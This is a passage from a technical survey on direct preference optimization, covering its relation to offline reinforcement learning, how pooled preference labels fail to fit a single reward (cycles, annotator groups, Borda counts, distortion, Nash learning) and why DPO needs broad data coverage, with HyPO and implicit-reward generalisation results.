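Pessimism isn't always the fastest way to learn, either. When the best action makes up more than half of the data, the error from choosing the most common action shrinks exponentially with $N$. The bounds are also hard to apply directly to language models. For problems with several contexts, Rashidinejad and colleagues' bound includes the number of contexts divided by $N$. In a language model, the contexts are prompts. If every prompt in a dataset is different, that ratio is at least 1 and the bound guarantees nothing. Most responses also appear only once, so counts are of little use for identifying which are uncertain. Pessimistic preference losses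 therefore need some other measure of uncertainty, and coverage theorems for DPO need assumptions about how the model generalises.

### Whether DPO is offline reinforcement learning

The table compares DPO with the methods above in their standard forms.

| Method | Feedback | Horizon | Constraint | Value function | Treatment of unseen actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Comparisons | One step | KL penalty towards the reference policy, built into the loss | None; log ratios act as rewards | No direct control over their probability |
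| BCQ | Rewards | Many steps | Candidates come from a model of the behaviour policy | Two Q-functions | Mostly excludes them from the choice |
| Advantage-weighted regression | Rewards | Many steps | KL limit relative to the behaviour policy, through weights | State value as a baseline | Gives them no weight in training |
| CQL | Rewards | Many steps | Penalty on values, not on the policy | Conservative Q-function | Lowers their estimated values |
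| IQL | Rewards | Many steps | Weighted imitation when extracting the policy | Q-function and an upper expectile | Never evaluates them |

DPO can reasonably be called offline reinforcement learning because it trains a policy for high expected reward on a fixed dataset, without further interaction. Its horizon is only one step, but Rashidinejad and colleagues treat one-step problems as special cases of the general problem. The optimum of DPO's objective also has the same form as that of advantage-weighted regression.

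One objection to classing DPO as offline reinforcement learning is that the standard definition assumes recorded rewards, whereas DPO has only comparisons and must infer rewards from them under the Bradley-Terry model. DPO also doesn't need to pass values back from later states, which is much of what makes offline reinforcement learning difficult. DPO's classification-like loss and lack of a value function are weaker objections, because advantage-weighted regression also trains its policy by supervised learning, and Kostrikov and colleagues describe offline methods that have no value function.

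DPO's failures stem most from how its constraint differs from those of classical methods, which try to keep the policy close to the data or rely less on estimates where data are scarce. DPO instead penalizes distance from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Staying close to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ means staying close to the data, at least in the objective, if $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ also generated the responses. If other models wrote them, DPO can keep a policy close to its reference while most of the responses it generates are absent from the dataset. DPO can reasonably be described as a method for a one-step offline problem with preference feedback, but it lacks the protections developed in offline reinforcement learning for unseen actions.

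## Checking whether one reward explains the comparisons

DPO treats every label as evidence about one latent reward. Some sets of preferences don't fit any single reward, and collecting more comparisons doesn't change that, so it makes sense to check the labels before checking which responses the data cover.

### What a single reward rules out

Since Bradley-Terry log-odds are differences in reward, they cancel round a loop of three responses, from A to B to C and back to A:

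$$\log\frac{p(A \succ B)}{p(B \succ A)} + \log\frac{p(B \succ C)}{p(C \succ B)} + \log\frac{p(C \succ A)}{p(A \succ C)} = 0.$$

If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two thirds of the time, then every term is $\log 2$ and the sum is about 2.08. No reward can produce these preferences, but they can arise even when every annotator is consistent, for example if a third of annotators rank the responses A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B.

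*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that influences the labels but is not an input to the reward model. Differences between annotators are one example, and a mixture of criteria is another. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, annotators judged about half of the comparisons by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness, but a model trained on the combined data does not receive the criterion as an input. Pooled labels generally don't follow the Bradley-Terry model, even if the labels from each person or criterion follow it exactly.

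Labelling errors can also break the loop condition. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) models two kinds of noise. Uncertain annotators choose as if every reward difference were divided by $\omega$. Their choices still follow a Bradley-Terry model, and the effect on DPO's optimum is the same as multiplying $\beta$ by $\omega$. Careless annotators flip a label with probability $\varepsilon$, regardless of the rewards, which turns a preference probability $p$ into $\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)p$. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a true reward gap of 2 looks like 0.99 and a gap of 4 looks like 1.32. If A is 2 above B and B is 2 above C, the apparent gaps add up to 1.97, but direct comparisons of A and C imply a gap of only 1.32.

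Flipping labels at a constant rate shrinks the gaps between responses without changing which one wins more often. Im and Li prove that, when preferred and rejected examples are well separated and data are plentiful, a model can still rank nearly all new pairs correctly at flip rates approaching one half. With less separation, it needs far more data. Their guarantee covers DPO and several related losses, but only for one-token responses. It also applies only to the ranking, while how far the policy moves depends on the size of the gaps. They cite estimates that over 25% of HH-RLHF labels are noise, but with one label per pair, a mistake can't be distinguished from a sincere disagreement.

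### Two groups with different values

Suppose 60% of annotators value A over B by 2, and 40% value B over A by 6. People in the larger group choose A 88.1% of the time, and people in the smaller group choose it 0.2% of the time. Pooled labels favour A in

$$0.6 \times 0.881 + 0.4 \times 0.002 \approx 52.9\%$$

of comparisons, so the fitted reward puts A ahead by 0.12. The mean reward favours B by 1.2, since $0.6 \times 2 - 0.4 \times 6 = -1.2$.

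The two disagree because the sigmoid flattens. A person whose reward for B is 6 higher than for A already chooses B almost every time, so raising the gap to 60 would lower A's pooled share by only a tenth of a percentage point. A small $\beta$ magnifies the error. If the reference policy gives A and B equal probability and $\beta = 0.1$, DPO's optimum gives A 76.5%, while the optimum for the mean reward gives B nearly all the probability.

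More comparisons of the same kind would not help. If everyone in a population valued A over B by 0.12, the pooled labels would be the same, but A would have the higher mean reward. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic algorithm can always recover the ranking by mean reward from pooled comparisons, even with unlimited data.

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, argue that the mean is the right target because comparisons determine each group's rewards only up to an added constant. Changing that constant can change which group is worst off, so comparisons can't determine which response maximises the worst-off group's reward. The constants don't affect how a weighted sum of the groups' rewards ranks responses, and weighting each person equally gives the mean. However, under Bradley-Terry, more consistent choices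 imply a stronger preference. The 40% in the example may care more than the others, or they may just answer more predictably. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

### Rewards fitted to a cycle

With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair in the three-way cycle, the fitted rewards are equal and the model predicts 50% for every pair. Suppose instead that the dataset compares A with B and B with C ten times as often as C with A. The best-fitting rewards are then about 0.52 for A, 0 for B and −0.52 for C. The model predicts that A beats C 74% of the time, but the true figure is 33%.

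If A and B are the rare pair instead, B ranks first, and if B and C are the rare pair, C does. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a uniform reference policy, whichever ranks first gets over 99% of the probability, so the policy's behaviour depends entirely on which pair the developer happened to compare least.

Near-duplicates can cause the same imbalance. The ten-to-one proportions arise if the developer samples responses independently and B is ten times as common as A or C, for instance because the sampling model produced ten paraphrases of B. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes a remedy that gives less weight to responses that resemble many others, though someone must decide how to measure similarity.

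How often each response appears in the data can also change DPO's ranking, even when the preferences contain no cycle. Shirali and colleagues construct an example with two equally common types of user, where raising one response's share of the data from 2% to 4% reverses DPO's ranking of the other two.

### What pooled comparisons recover

Pooled comparisons do recover something definite. The Borda count of a response is the probability that it beats a randomly sampled alternative:

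$$B(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \mu}\big[p(y \succ y')\big].$$

The name comes from an eighteenth-century voting rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward fitted with the Bradley-Terry loss ranks responses by their Borda counts. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. Setting the derivative of the loss with respect to $r(y)$ to zero gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \mu}\big[\sigma(r(y) - r(y'))\big] = B(y).$$

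The left side increases with $r(y)$, so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher fitted reward. Shirali and colleagues show that the same holds for DPO, where the implicit reward takes the place of $r$. The ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, rather than the final probability, therefore follows the Borda ranking.

The theorem assumes unlimited data, independently sampled responses and a reward that can take any value on each response. A model that must score all responses with shared parameters can contradict even a unanimous preference. Halpern and colleagues describe a linear reward model that ranks two responses in the opposite order to every annotator.

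If annotators always choose the response they value more, the Borda count is roughly a response's average percentile in each person's own ranking, so it discards most information about how strongly people prefer one response to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly have high incomes. Most of them slightly prefer not to read about a grant for low-income students, and their votes outnumber the votes of the few who need the information badly. The Borda count still ranks responses in the same order as their mean value when individual departures from the mean are independent and have the same distribution for every response, so ordinary random variation in judgement need not change the ranking.

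Borda can also rank an option first when its mean reward is lower than that of the alternatives. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, a third of users strongly want long summaries, a third strongly want short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium ones. Medium summaries have a mean reward of 1, compared with 1.33 for long and short ones, but they rank first because they win 50.3% of comparisons against each of the other two.

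### How much average welfare this can cost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss by distortion, which is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the trained policy, in the worst case over populations. They scale each person's utilities to lie between 0 and 1, and suppose that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $\sigma(\eta(u(y_1) - u(y_2)))$. A larger $\eta$ means more predictable choices. (They call this parameter $\beta$, but it is not DPO's $\beta$.)

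With one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\eta}{2} \cdot \frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}.$$

If people choose a worthless response over a perfect one 1% of the time, $\eta$ is about 4.6 and the bound is 2.34. For example, suppose 2.3% of people give response A a utility of 1 and every other response 0, while the rest give A a utility of 0 and every other response 0.01. Every pooled comparison is then an even split, so the data don't distinguish A from the other responses, even though A's average utility is 0.023 and theirs is 0.0098.

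Nash learning, described below, achieves this bound. Without a KL constraint, RLHF and DPO choose the Borda winner, whose distortion is strictly worse. This distortion grows at least in proportion to $\eta$, about twice as fast as the best possible rate. It is at most the square of the bound above, or 5.5 in the example.

A KL constraint can make matters much worse. Suppose $\eta = 5$ and there are three responses. For 97% of people, A is worth 0.2, B is worth 0 and C is worth 1. For the other 3%, B is worth 1 and the others are worth 0. A has over six times B's average utility and beats it in 71% of direct comparisons. But B beats C 3.6% of the time, while A beats C 3.2% of the time, so if nearly every comparison in the data involves C, B gets a higher fitted reward than A. When the reference policy gives C a negligible probability, the trained policy still puts nearly all its probability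 on A and B, and training shifts probability from A to B.

Gölz and colleagues use a construction like this to show that distortion can grow exponentially with $\eta$. Distortion can be unbounded if the two responses in a pair are not sampled independently. The exponential result relies on a large mismatch between the sampling distribution and the reference policy, and they leave open how large the distortion can be when the two are the same. These results describe worst cases, so they don't predict the loss on a typical dataset.

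A later paper, *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026), examines which participants and groups bear the loss. It also studies rules under which nobody gains by misreporting their preferences, a guarantee Borda lacks. Its main example is random dictatorship, which follows the preferences of one participant chosen at random.

### Group-robust objectives and personal rewards

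If the dataset records each annotator's group, a developer can train on the group with the highest loss. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, minimise

$$\max_{g}\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi_\theta; \mathcal{D}_g),$$

where $\mathcal{D}_g$ contains the comparisons from group $g$. Their algorithm raises a group's weight according to its accumulated loss and multiplies that group's gradients by the weight. (They abbreviate the method to GRPO, but it has nothing to do with the reinforcement learning algorithm of the same name.)

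They also put the group's identity in the prompt, so in the two-group example the model can learn a gap of 2 for one group and −6 for the other. Without that information, the worst-group loss is lowest when the fitted gap is zero, because moving towards A raises the smaller group's loss and moving towards B raises the larger group's. The policy would then keep the reference's odds.

A group can have a high loss even when the model serves it well. At the exact optimum for each group, the larger group still has a loss of 0.37 and the smaller group 0.02, because the larger group's choices are less predictable. The algorithm would therefore keep putting weight on the larger group after the model had learned its preferences. Ramesh and colleagues warn that the objective may be too conservative and may lower average performance.

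Other methods condition the reward on the individual annotator. No annotator provides enough labels to train a separate model, so these methods typically estimate a few numbers per person and share all other parameters across annotators. They need annotator identities during training and some information about the user at deployment. Halpern and colleagues note that personalisation may also narrow what people read and reinforce their existing views. But the potential gain is large. In the two-group example, giving each group its preferred response raises the average reward by 1.2 compared with always giving B, and by 2.4 compared with always giving A.

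### Nash learning and self-play

Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues proposed, does without a reward. It looks for a policy that no other policy beats:

$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_{\pi}\, \min_{\pi'}\; p(\pi \succ \pi'),$$

where $p(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the probability that people prefer a response from $\pi$ to one from $\pi'$. In the three-way cycle, the solution gives each response a probability of one third, and every opponent then wins exactly half the time. For an open-ended language model, developers approximate the solution through self-play, training the policy against responses from its own earlier versions. Swamy and colleagues proposed a method of this kind. A KL penalty can keep both players near the reference policy.

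Gölz and colleagues' guarantee for Nash learning follows from the definition of the Nash policy. This policy wins at least half of its comparisons with the best policy within the same KL limit, so its average utility can be only a bounded amount lower. The guarantee holds however unevenly the dataset samples the pairs, as long as it has enough data on each.

However, Nash learning doesn't recover the intensity of preferences. In the two-group example, A beats B in 52.9% of comparisons, so the unconstrained Nash policy always chooses A. Self-play also needs fresh samples and some way to judge them, so it loses much of DPO's simplicity.

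A good result for the whole population may still leave some groups worse off. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend the guarantee to every group on a list fixed in advance, even if the groups overlap. The policy takes a user's group memberships as input, and the data it needs grows only logarithmically with the number of groups.

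One test of the method used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person. Distortion for the worst-off group averaged 1.08, against 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning and 1.12 for choosing a coffee uniformly at random. Ordinary Nash learning, which trains on the population as a whole, therefore gave the worst-off group a worse result than random choice. The researchers had seen some of the data when they chose the groups, and choosing among four coffees is far simpler than training a language model.

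### Failures that DPO shares with reward models

Borda aggregation, distortion, sensitivity to pair frequencies and label noise affect standard RLHF as well as DPO. But a separate reward model lets the developer intervene before training the policy. With group labels, for example, the developer could fit a reward to each group, recover the gaps of 2 and −6, and train the policy on the weighted average of the rewards.

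Another intervention, from Siththaranjan and colleagues, is a reward model that predicts a distribution of scores for each response instead of a single score. The width of the distribution reflects disagreement in the labels. They tested reward models on pairs of responses, one safe and one harmful, to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into misbehaving. A standard model trained on all of HH-RLHF preferred the harmful response in 25.1% of pairs. When they scored responses by the bottom 1% of the predicted distribution, that figure fell to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. They did not train a policy on these scores. Standard DPO cannot produce a cautious score like this because it has only one implicit reward per response.

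Shirali and colleagues identify a limitation specific to direct methods. For data in which every type of user labels every pair, they give a loss that converges to the policy with the best mean reward. This loss learns only from pairs on which all types agree, and they prove that no direct loss with this guarantee can use the rest. In the two-group example, one annotator from each group would agree only 12% of the time, so the developer has to discard 88% of the labelled pairs. The remaining pairs do contain the right information, since they favour B by odds of $e^4$, where the exponent is the sum of the two groups' reward gaps in B's favour (6 − 2). With less information, such as two comparisons from the same person, Shirali and colleagues can correct DPO only approximately.

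### Practical tests

The tests below need a few hundred pairs with several labels each, which most preference datasets lack. Developers who collect their own labels should keep every label and the annotator's identity, instead of recording only the majority's choice. A majority vote turns a 53% preference into a unanimous one, and the DPO loss then keeps falling as the gap between the two responses' implicit rewards widens.

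The table shows the result each test would give in the two examples. For the cycle, it assumes three groups of annotators with fixed rankings.

| Test | If one reward explains the labels | Two-group example | Three-way cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on repeated labels | Same person and different people agree equally often | 87% for the same person, 50% for different people | 100% for the same person, 56% for different people |
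| Preference for A over B, by group | Equal in every group | 88% and 0.2% | 100%, 0% and 100% |
| Sum of log-odds round a loop | 0 | Needs a third response | 2.08 |
| Predicted and actual win rates on held-out pairs | Equal for every pair | Both 53% | For A against C, 74% predicted and 33% actual, if B is oversampled |

Having annotators label the same comparisons twice can reveal differences between them even without information about groups. People may remember their earlier answers, though, so the repeats should come some time later, with the responses in a different order. Measuring agreement by group avoids this problem but only finds differences between groups that the developer thought to record.

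Counting cycles is a weak test. If three responses are equally good and a different annotator labels each pair, a cycle appears by chance 25% of the time. That is the highest rate possible under Bradley-Terry, and the two-thirds cycle raises it only to 33%. Counting also can't detect that cycle unless the labels come from different people, because each annotator in the example is consistent. With enough labels per pair, the sum of log-odds is a much more sensitive test.

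Calibration means that responses the model expects to win 70% of the time do win about 70% of the time. Good overall calibration doesn't show that one reward explains the comparisons. In the balanced cycle, the model predicts 50% for every pair, and if the order of the responses is random, the first one does win half the time. The two-group example also passes every calibration test on pooled labels, because a single gap of 0.12 fits them perfectly. Developers should therefore check calibration separately for each group of annotators, type of response and pair of source models. They can also fit an ordinary reward model to the same data. If its errors match those of DPO's implicit reward, the labels are the likely cause. If only DPO is miscalibrated, the problem probably lies in its training.

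Siththaranjan and colleagues' distributional reward model provides a further test. It estimates $r^2$, the share of the variation in scores that the prompt and response explain. On the real dataset HH-RLHF, one version of the model gave 0.89 for the helpfulness half, 0.77 for the harmlessness half and 0.53 for the two combined. A second version gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. The lower values for the combined data show that both versions detected the mixture of criteria without seeing which criterion applied to each pair. But their values for the same data differed too much for a fixed threshold to separate good datasets from bad ones. The measure is most useful for comparing subsets with the same model, for example to decide whether to pool two sources of labels.

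## Checking which responses the data cover

Even if the labels pass these tests and one reward explains them all, a policy can fit every comparison and still put most of its probability on text that nobody has judged. The earlier example with the missing response A showed this.

### Two policies with the same loss

In this example, a prompt has three possible responses, $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$, to which the reference policy gives probabilities of 0.499, 0.499 and 0.002. If a developer samples two responses from this policy, there is a 99.6% chance that neither is $y_3$. We therefore assume that the dataset compares only $y_1$ and $y_2$. We also assume that the reward of $y_1$ is higher by 1 and that $\beta = 1$. The table compares two policies, one near the reference and one far from it.

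| | Near policy | Far policy |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of $y_1$, $y_2$, $y_3$ | 0.73, 0.268, 0.002 | 0.073, 0.027, 0.9 |
| Implicit reward of $y_1$ minus that of $y_2$ | 1.002 | 0.995 |
| DPO loss | 0.5822 | 0.5822 |
| KL divergence from the reference | 0.11 | 5.3 |
| Coverage coefficient | 1.2 | 405 |
| Largest probability ratio to the reference | 1.46 | 450 |

The far policy gives $y_1$ and $y_2$ about a tenth of the probability that the near policy gives them. The ratio of $y_1$'s probability to $y_2$'s is the same under both policies, apart from rounding, and the loss depends only on that ratio. In general, multiplying the probabilities of all compared responses to a prompt by the same factor leaves the loss unchanged, wherever the remaining probability goes.

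The far policy's implicit reward is 8.0 higher for $y_3$ than for $y_1$, which implies that $y_3$ would win 99.97% of comparisons with $y_1$, although the data contain no such comparison. If $y_2$ and $y_3$ both have a true reward of 0, the far policy scores about −5.2 on the RLHF objective, while the near policy scores 0.62 and the reference 0.50.

The loss alone doesn't determine which of these policies training will find. If each response had its own logit (the score that a softmax turns into a probability), plain gradient descent from the reference would raise the logit of $y_1$, lower that of $y_2$ by the same amount and leave that of $y_3$ unchanged. It would end up almost exactly at the near policy. But in a neural network the responses share parameters, so training on $y_1$ and $y_2$ also changes the logit of $y_3$, possibly in the wrong direction.

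### Why DPO needs global coverage

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, prove what DPO requires of its data. They measure coverage by the largest probability ratio instead of the average, and their main results assume that the reference policy wrote the responses. Global coverage means that there is a constant $C_{\text{glo}}$ such that, for every policy $\pi$,

$$\max_{x,y} \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C_{\text{glo}}.$$

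Since "every policy" includes policies that always give the same response, the reference must give each response a probability of at least $1/C_{\text{glo}}$. In the example, $C_{\text{glo}}$ is 500.

They also assume that the implicit reward $\hat r$ is accurate on average over the reference policy's responses:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[\big(\hat r(x,y) + \beta \log Z(x) - r^*(x,y)\big)^2\Big] \le \varepsilon.$$

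This is a generous assumption, because comparisons don't determine the shift $\beta \log Z(x)$.

Let $J$ be the RLHF objective with the true reward. Under both assumptions, the DPO policy $\hat\pi$ loses at most an amount of the order of $C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ compared with the optimum $\pi^*$. The proof uses the fact that $\hat\pi$ is optimal for its own implicit reward, so under that reward $\pi^*$ cannot score higher. The KL terms cancel, which leaves

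$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*}\big[r^* - \hat r\big] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \hat\pi}\big[r^* - \hat r\big].$$

The right side is the error in the reward difference between a response from $\pi^*$ and one from $\hat\pi$. The accuracy assumption limits this error only for pairs from the reference policy. Drawing the two responses from $\pi^*$ and $\hat\pi$ instead can multiply the mean squared error by up to $C_{\text{glo}}^2$, and taking the square root gives the bound. The accuracy assumption is essential, since *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) argues that global coverage alone does not guarantee the optimal policy.

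For responses of 100 tokens, $C_{\text{glo}}$ is at least $10^{470}$, so the bound guarantees nothing useful. Song and colleagues also prove that DPO has no guarantee if global coverage fails. Suppose $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_3) = 0$, so that $\pi^*$ never gives $y_3$. DPO could learn a policy that multiplies the probabilities $\pi^*$ gives to $y_1$ and $y_2$ by $e^{-\sqrt{\varepsilon}/\beta}$ and moves the remaining probability to $y_3$. The implicit rewards of $y_1$ and $y_2$ are then wrong by only $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, which the accuracy assumption allows. But the KL divergence is infinite because the policy gives a response that the reference never does, so $J = -\infty$. With $\beta = 0.1$, a reward error of 0.1 is enough to move 63% of the probability to $y_3$.

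This counterexample is somewhat artificial because a softmax never gives a response a probability of exactly zero. When the minimum probability is positive, the KL divergence can't exceed the log of the reciprocal of that minimum. This limit is 6.2 in the three-response example but at least 1,082 for responses of 100 tokens, so the damage can still be severe.

### How a KL penalty disappears from the loss

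The DPO loss doesn't limit the KL divergence, even though it is derived from a KL penalty. Under the far policy, $y_3$ has a log ratio of 6.1 and makes up 90% of the output. It accounts for all of the large divergence but never enters the loss, because it is not in the dataset.

The derivation would still control the divergence if the implicit reward were correct for every response. Song and colleagues point out that supervised learning can make it accurate only on average over the data, which is a much weaker condition. Suppose the implicit reward is 20 too high for a response with a reference probability of 1 in 160,000, and correct for all others. The mean squared error is only 0.0025. But if all the true rewards are equal and $\beta = 1$, the corresponding policy gives this response 99.97% of the time.

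Reversing the KL divergence, so that it averages over the reference policy's responses, doesn't solve the problem. The reversed divergence is about 8.0 in this example, and Song and colleagues use a similar construction to show that it can be arbitrarily large while the reward error shrinks. They also prove that, without global coverage, the same failure occurs with IPO, a related loss that replaces the logistic function with a squared error.

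### Why a bounded reward helps RLHF

RLHF knows no more about $y_3$ than DPO does, but its KL penalty applies to fresh samples, and this limits the KL divergence if the learned reward is bounded. Suppose every learned reward lies between $-R'$ and $R'$. The trained policy must score at least as well as the reference policy, which pays no penalty. Its KL penalty therefore can't exceed its gain in average learned reward, which is at most $2R'$:

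$$\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{RLHF}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \le \frac{2R'}{\beta}.$$

So RLHF needs a bound on the probability ratio only for policies within this distance of the reference. Song and colleagues prove that if $C_{\text{KL}}$ is that bound, the loss in $J$ is at most of order $C_{\text{KL}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. In the three-response example, suppose a reward model whose scores are limited to between −1 and 1 scores $y_1$ at 0.5, $y_2$ at −0.5 and, by mistake, $y_3$ at 1. The optimal RLHF policy still produces $y_3$ less than 0.5% of the time.

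The theorem depends heavily on the assumption that the reward model is bounded. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the counterexample to DPO would also apply to RLHF if the reward model were unbounded. They defend the assumption by arguing that developers routinely clip or normalise rewards during reinforcement learning, while DPO's log ratios have no natural limit. The theorem also assumes that the reinforcement learning stage finds the exact optimum.

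A limit on KL divergence does not guarantee good coverage either. A policy can give 1% of its probability to a response that is 100,000 times rarer under the reference and still have a KL divergence slightly below the near policy's 0.11. Song and colleagues therefore conjecture that RLHF cannot succeed with data that cover only the optimal policy. According to earlier theory they cite, an explicitly pessimistic algorithm can succeed with such data, but it takes too much computation to run on language models. χPO, a variant of DPO, instead uses a penalty that grows much faster with the probability ratio.

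Fresh samples without new labels also can't supply missing information about preferences. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) proves a lower bound for every method that learns only from $n$ labelled pairs sampled from an initial policy. In the worst case, the expected KL divergence from the optimal policy to the learned one is at least of the order of $C/n$ once $n$ is large, where a larger $C$ means worse coverage. If $C is ten times larger, keeping the bound the same requires ten times as many comparisons. The bound also applies to RLHF with a frozen reward model. If another model wrote the responses, the bound depends on that model's coverage.

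### When shared features fill the gap

The guarantees above treat each response as unrelated to the others, but a language model can generalise between similar responses. Song and colleagues give an example in which this lets DPO find a good response that is missing from the data. They describe each response by two features:

$$\phi(y_1) = (1, 0), \qquad \phi(y_2) = (\tfrac12, \tfrac12), \qquad \phi(y_3) = (0, 1).$$

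The reward and the policy's logits are both linear in these features, the reference policy is uniform, and the data compare only $y_1$ and $y_2$. With reward weights of (1, 10), the three rewards are 1, 5.5 and 10. (The paper prints the weights as (10, 1), which would make $y_1$ the best response, but its conclusion requires the opposite order.)

The comparisons show that $y_2$ is 4.5 better than $y_1$. The features change from $y_2$ to $y_3$ exactly as they do from $y_1$ to $y_2$, so a linear implicit reward must put $y_3$ another 4.5 higher. At $\beta = 1$, DPO's optimum is about (0.0001, 0.011, 0.989). Both compared responses become less probable, while the probability of $y_3$, which is missing from the comparisons and is the best of the three, rises from a third to almost 1. A fall in the probability of preferred responses is therefore not always a sign of failure.

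The probability ratio is the wrong measure of coverage here, since it is infinite for $y_3$. A better one uses the features:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\phi(y)^\top \Sigma_\mu^{-1} \phi(y)\big], \qquad \Sigma_\mu = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\big[\phi(y)\phi(y)^\top\big].$$

If $y_1$ and $y_2$ are equally common in the data, a policy that always gives $y_1$ scores 2, as does one that always gives $y_2$, while one that always gives $y_3$ scores 10. The missing response, $y_3$, is harder to judge than the others, but the data still provide enough information to judge it. Kim and colleagues use a related measure in their bound and note that it can be far smaller than the largest probability ratio.

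However, DPO gets $y_3$ right only because the true reward is linear in the same features. Suppose instead that the features represent length, with $y_1$ short, $y_2$ moderate and $y_3$ extremely long, and that people like moderate responses best. The data would look the same, and DPO would train the model to write extremely long responses.

Song and colleagues also simulated 100 responses with 16 features each, using 10,000 comparisons among only 50 of them. The best response was not among those 50, but both DPO and RLHF raised its probability, while the average log probability of preferred responses fell. In a second simulation, with 500 responses and no shared features, DPO raised the average probability of the 250 responses missing from the comparisons, whatever their quality. This result probably depends on the optimiser or the starting policy, because plain gradient descent can only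 lower the total probability of missing responses when each response has its own logit and the policy starts uniform.

### Adding the KL penalty back

Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), which Song and colleagues propose in the same paper, restores the missing penalty. It minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) + \lambda\, \text{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Each HyPO training step computes the DPO loss on a batch of comparisons and samples new responses from the current policy. The average log ratio of the new responses estimates the KL divergence, which a reinforcement learning update then reduces. The new responses need no labels or reward model. If the added KL term keeps the divergence within $2R'/\beta$, HyPO has the same kind of guarantee as RLHF.

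In the three-response example, even $\lambda = 0.0001$ adds about 0.0005 more to the far policy's loss than to the near policy's, which is about 200 times the difference between their DPO losses. But the penalty is only a form of caution, and it would hold $y_3$ back just as strongly if $y_3$ were excellent.

Song and colleagues tested HyPO in 2024 on models that are small by today's standards. They trained Pythia models on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit post summaries, with three random seeds and had GPT-4 judge the results.

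| Model | Method | Win rate | KL divergence | 
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

The reduction in KL divergence is clear, but the gain in win rate is less certain for the smaller model, where the standard deviation across seeds was about 2.5 points for each method. HyPO still did worse than published PPO results, which Song and colleagues take as a sign that coverage doesn't explain all of RLHF's advantage. A KL divergence of 49 is large for summaries of at most 53 tokens, so HyPO's policy was not close to its reference. Training HyPO took four to five hours, compared with one to two for DPO.

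They also fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct for general chat, updating only its last four layers. On AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated comparison of chat responses, the length-adjusted win rate was 26.0% before training, 28.4% after DPO and 30.7% after HyPO. On MT-Bench, another chat test, the scores were 8.10, 7.75 and 8.09, so HyPO avoided DPO's decline but did not improve on the original model. HyPO also included a length penalty in this experiment, so the KL penalty may not explain all of its advantage over DPO. HyPO took 18 hours to train, compared with three for DPO.

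### How well the implicit reward generalises

When a policy produces responses its training data don't cover, its behaviour depends on how the implicit reward generalises. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared DPO's implicit reward with an explicit reward model trained on the same preference data. They measured accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher reward.

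The experiments used Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B, trained on one of three preference datasets and tested on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on five other datasets. On the held-out pairs, the explicit reward model was more accurate than DPO's implicit reward in 52% of comparisons. On the other datasets, it was more accurate in over 90%, and the implicit reward's accuracy was 3 percentage points lower on average and 7 points lower in the worst case.

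The other datasets differed in both prompts and responses, so Lin and colleagues also tested each kind of shift separately with Gemma 2B. To change the prompts, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. To change the responses, they kept prompts from the training source but had versions of Llama 3 8B write new responses, which GPT-4 judged. The implicit reward did worse under both shifts. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiment, DPO beat PPO on news articles. Both results can hold because a policy can write good summaries even when its implicit reward ranks other models' summaries poorly.

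Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trace the gap to how each reward is computed. An explicit model scores a response from the network's internal representation, which can be similar for two phrasings of the same answer. The implicit reward adds up log ratios for the particular tokens in the response, so raising it for one phrasing may leave it unchanged for another, or even lower it. In tests with six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, the implicit reward did worse than the explicit model when the test responses were paraphrased or translated. It did as well or better when the domain changed to mathematics or code, so the finding of Lin and colleagues does not hold for every kind of shift.

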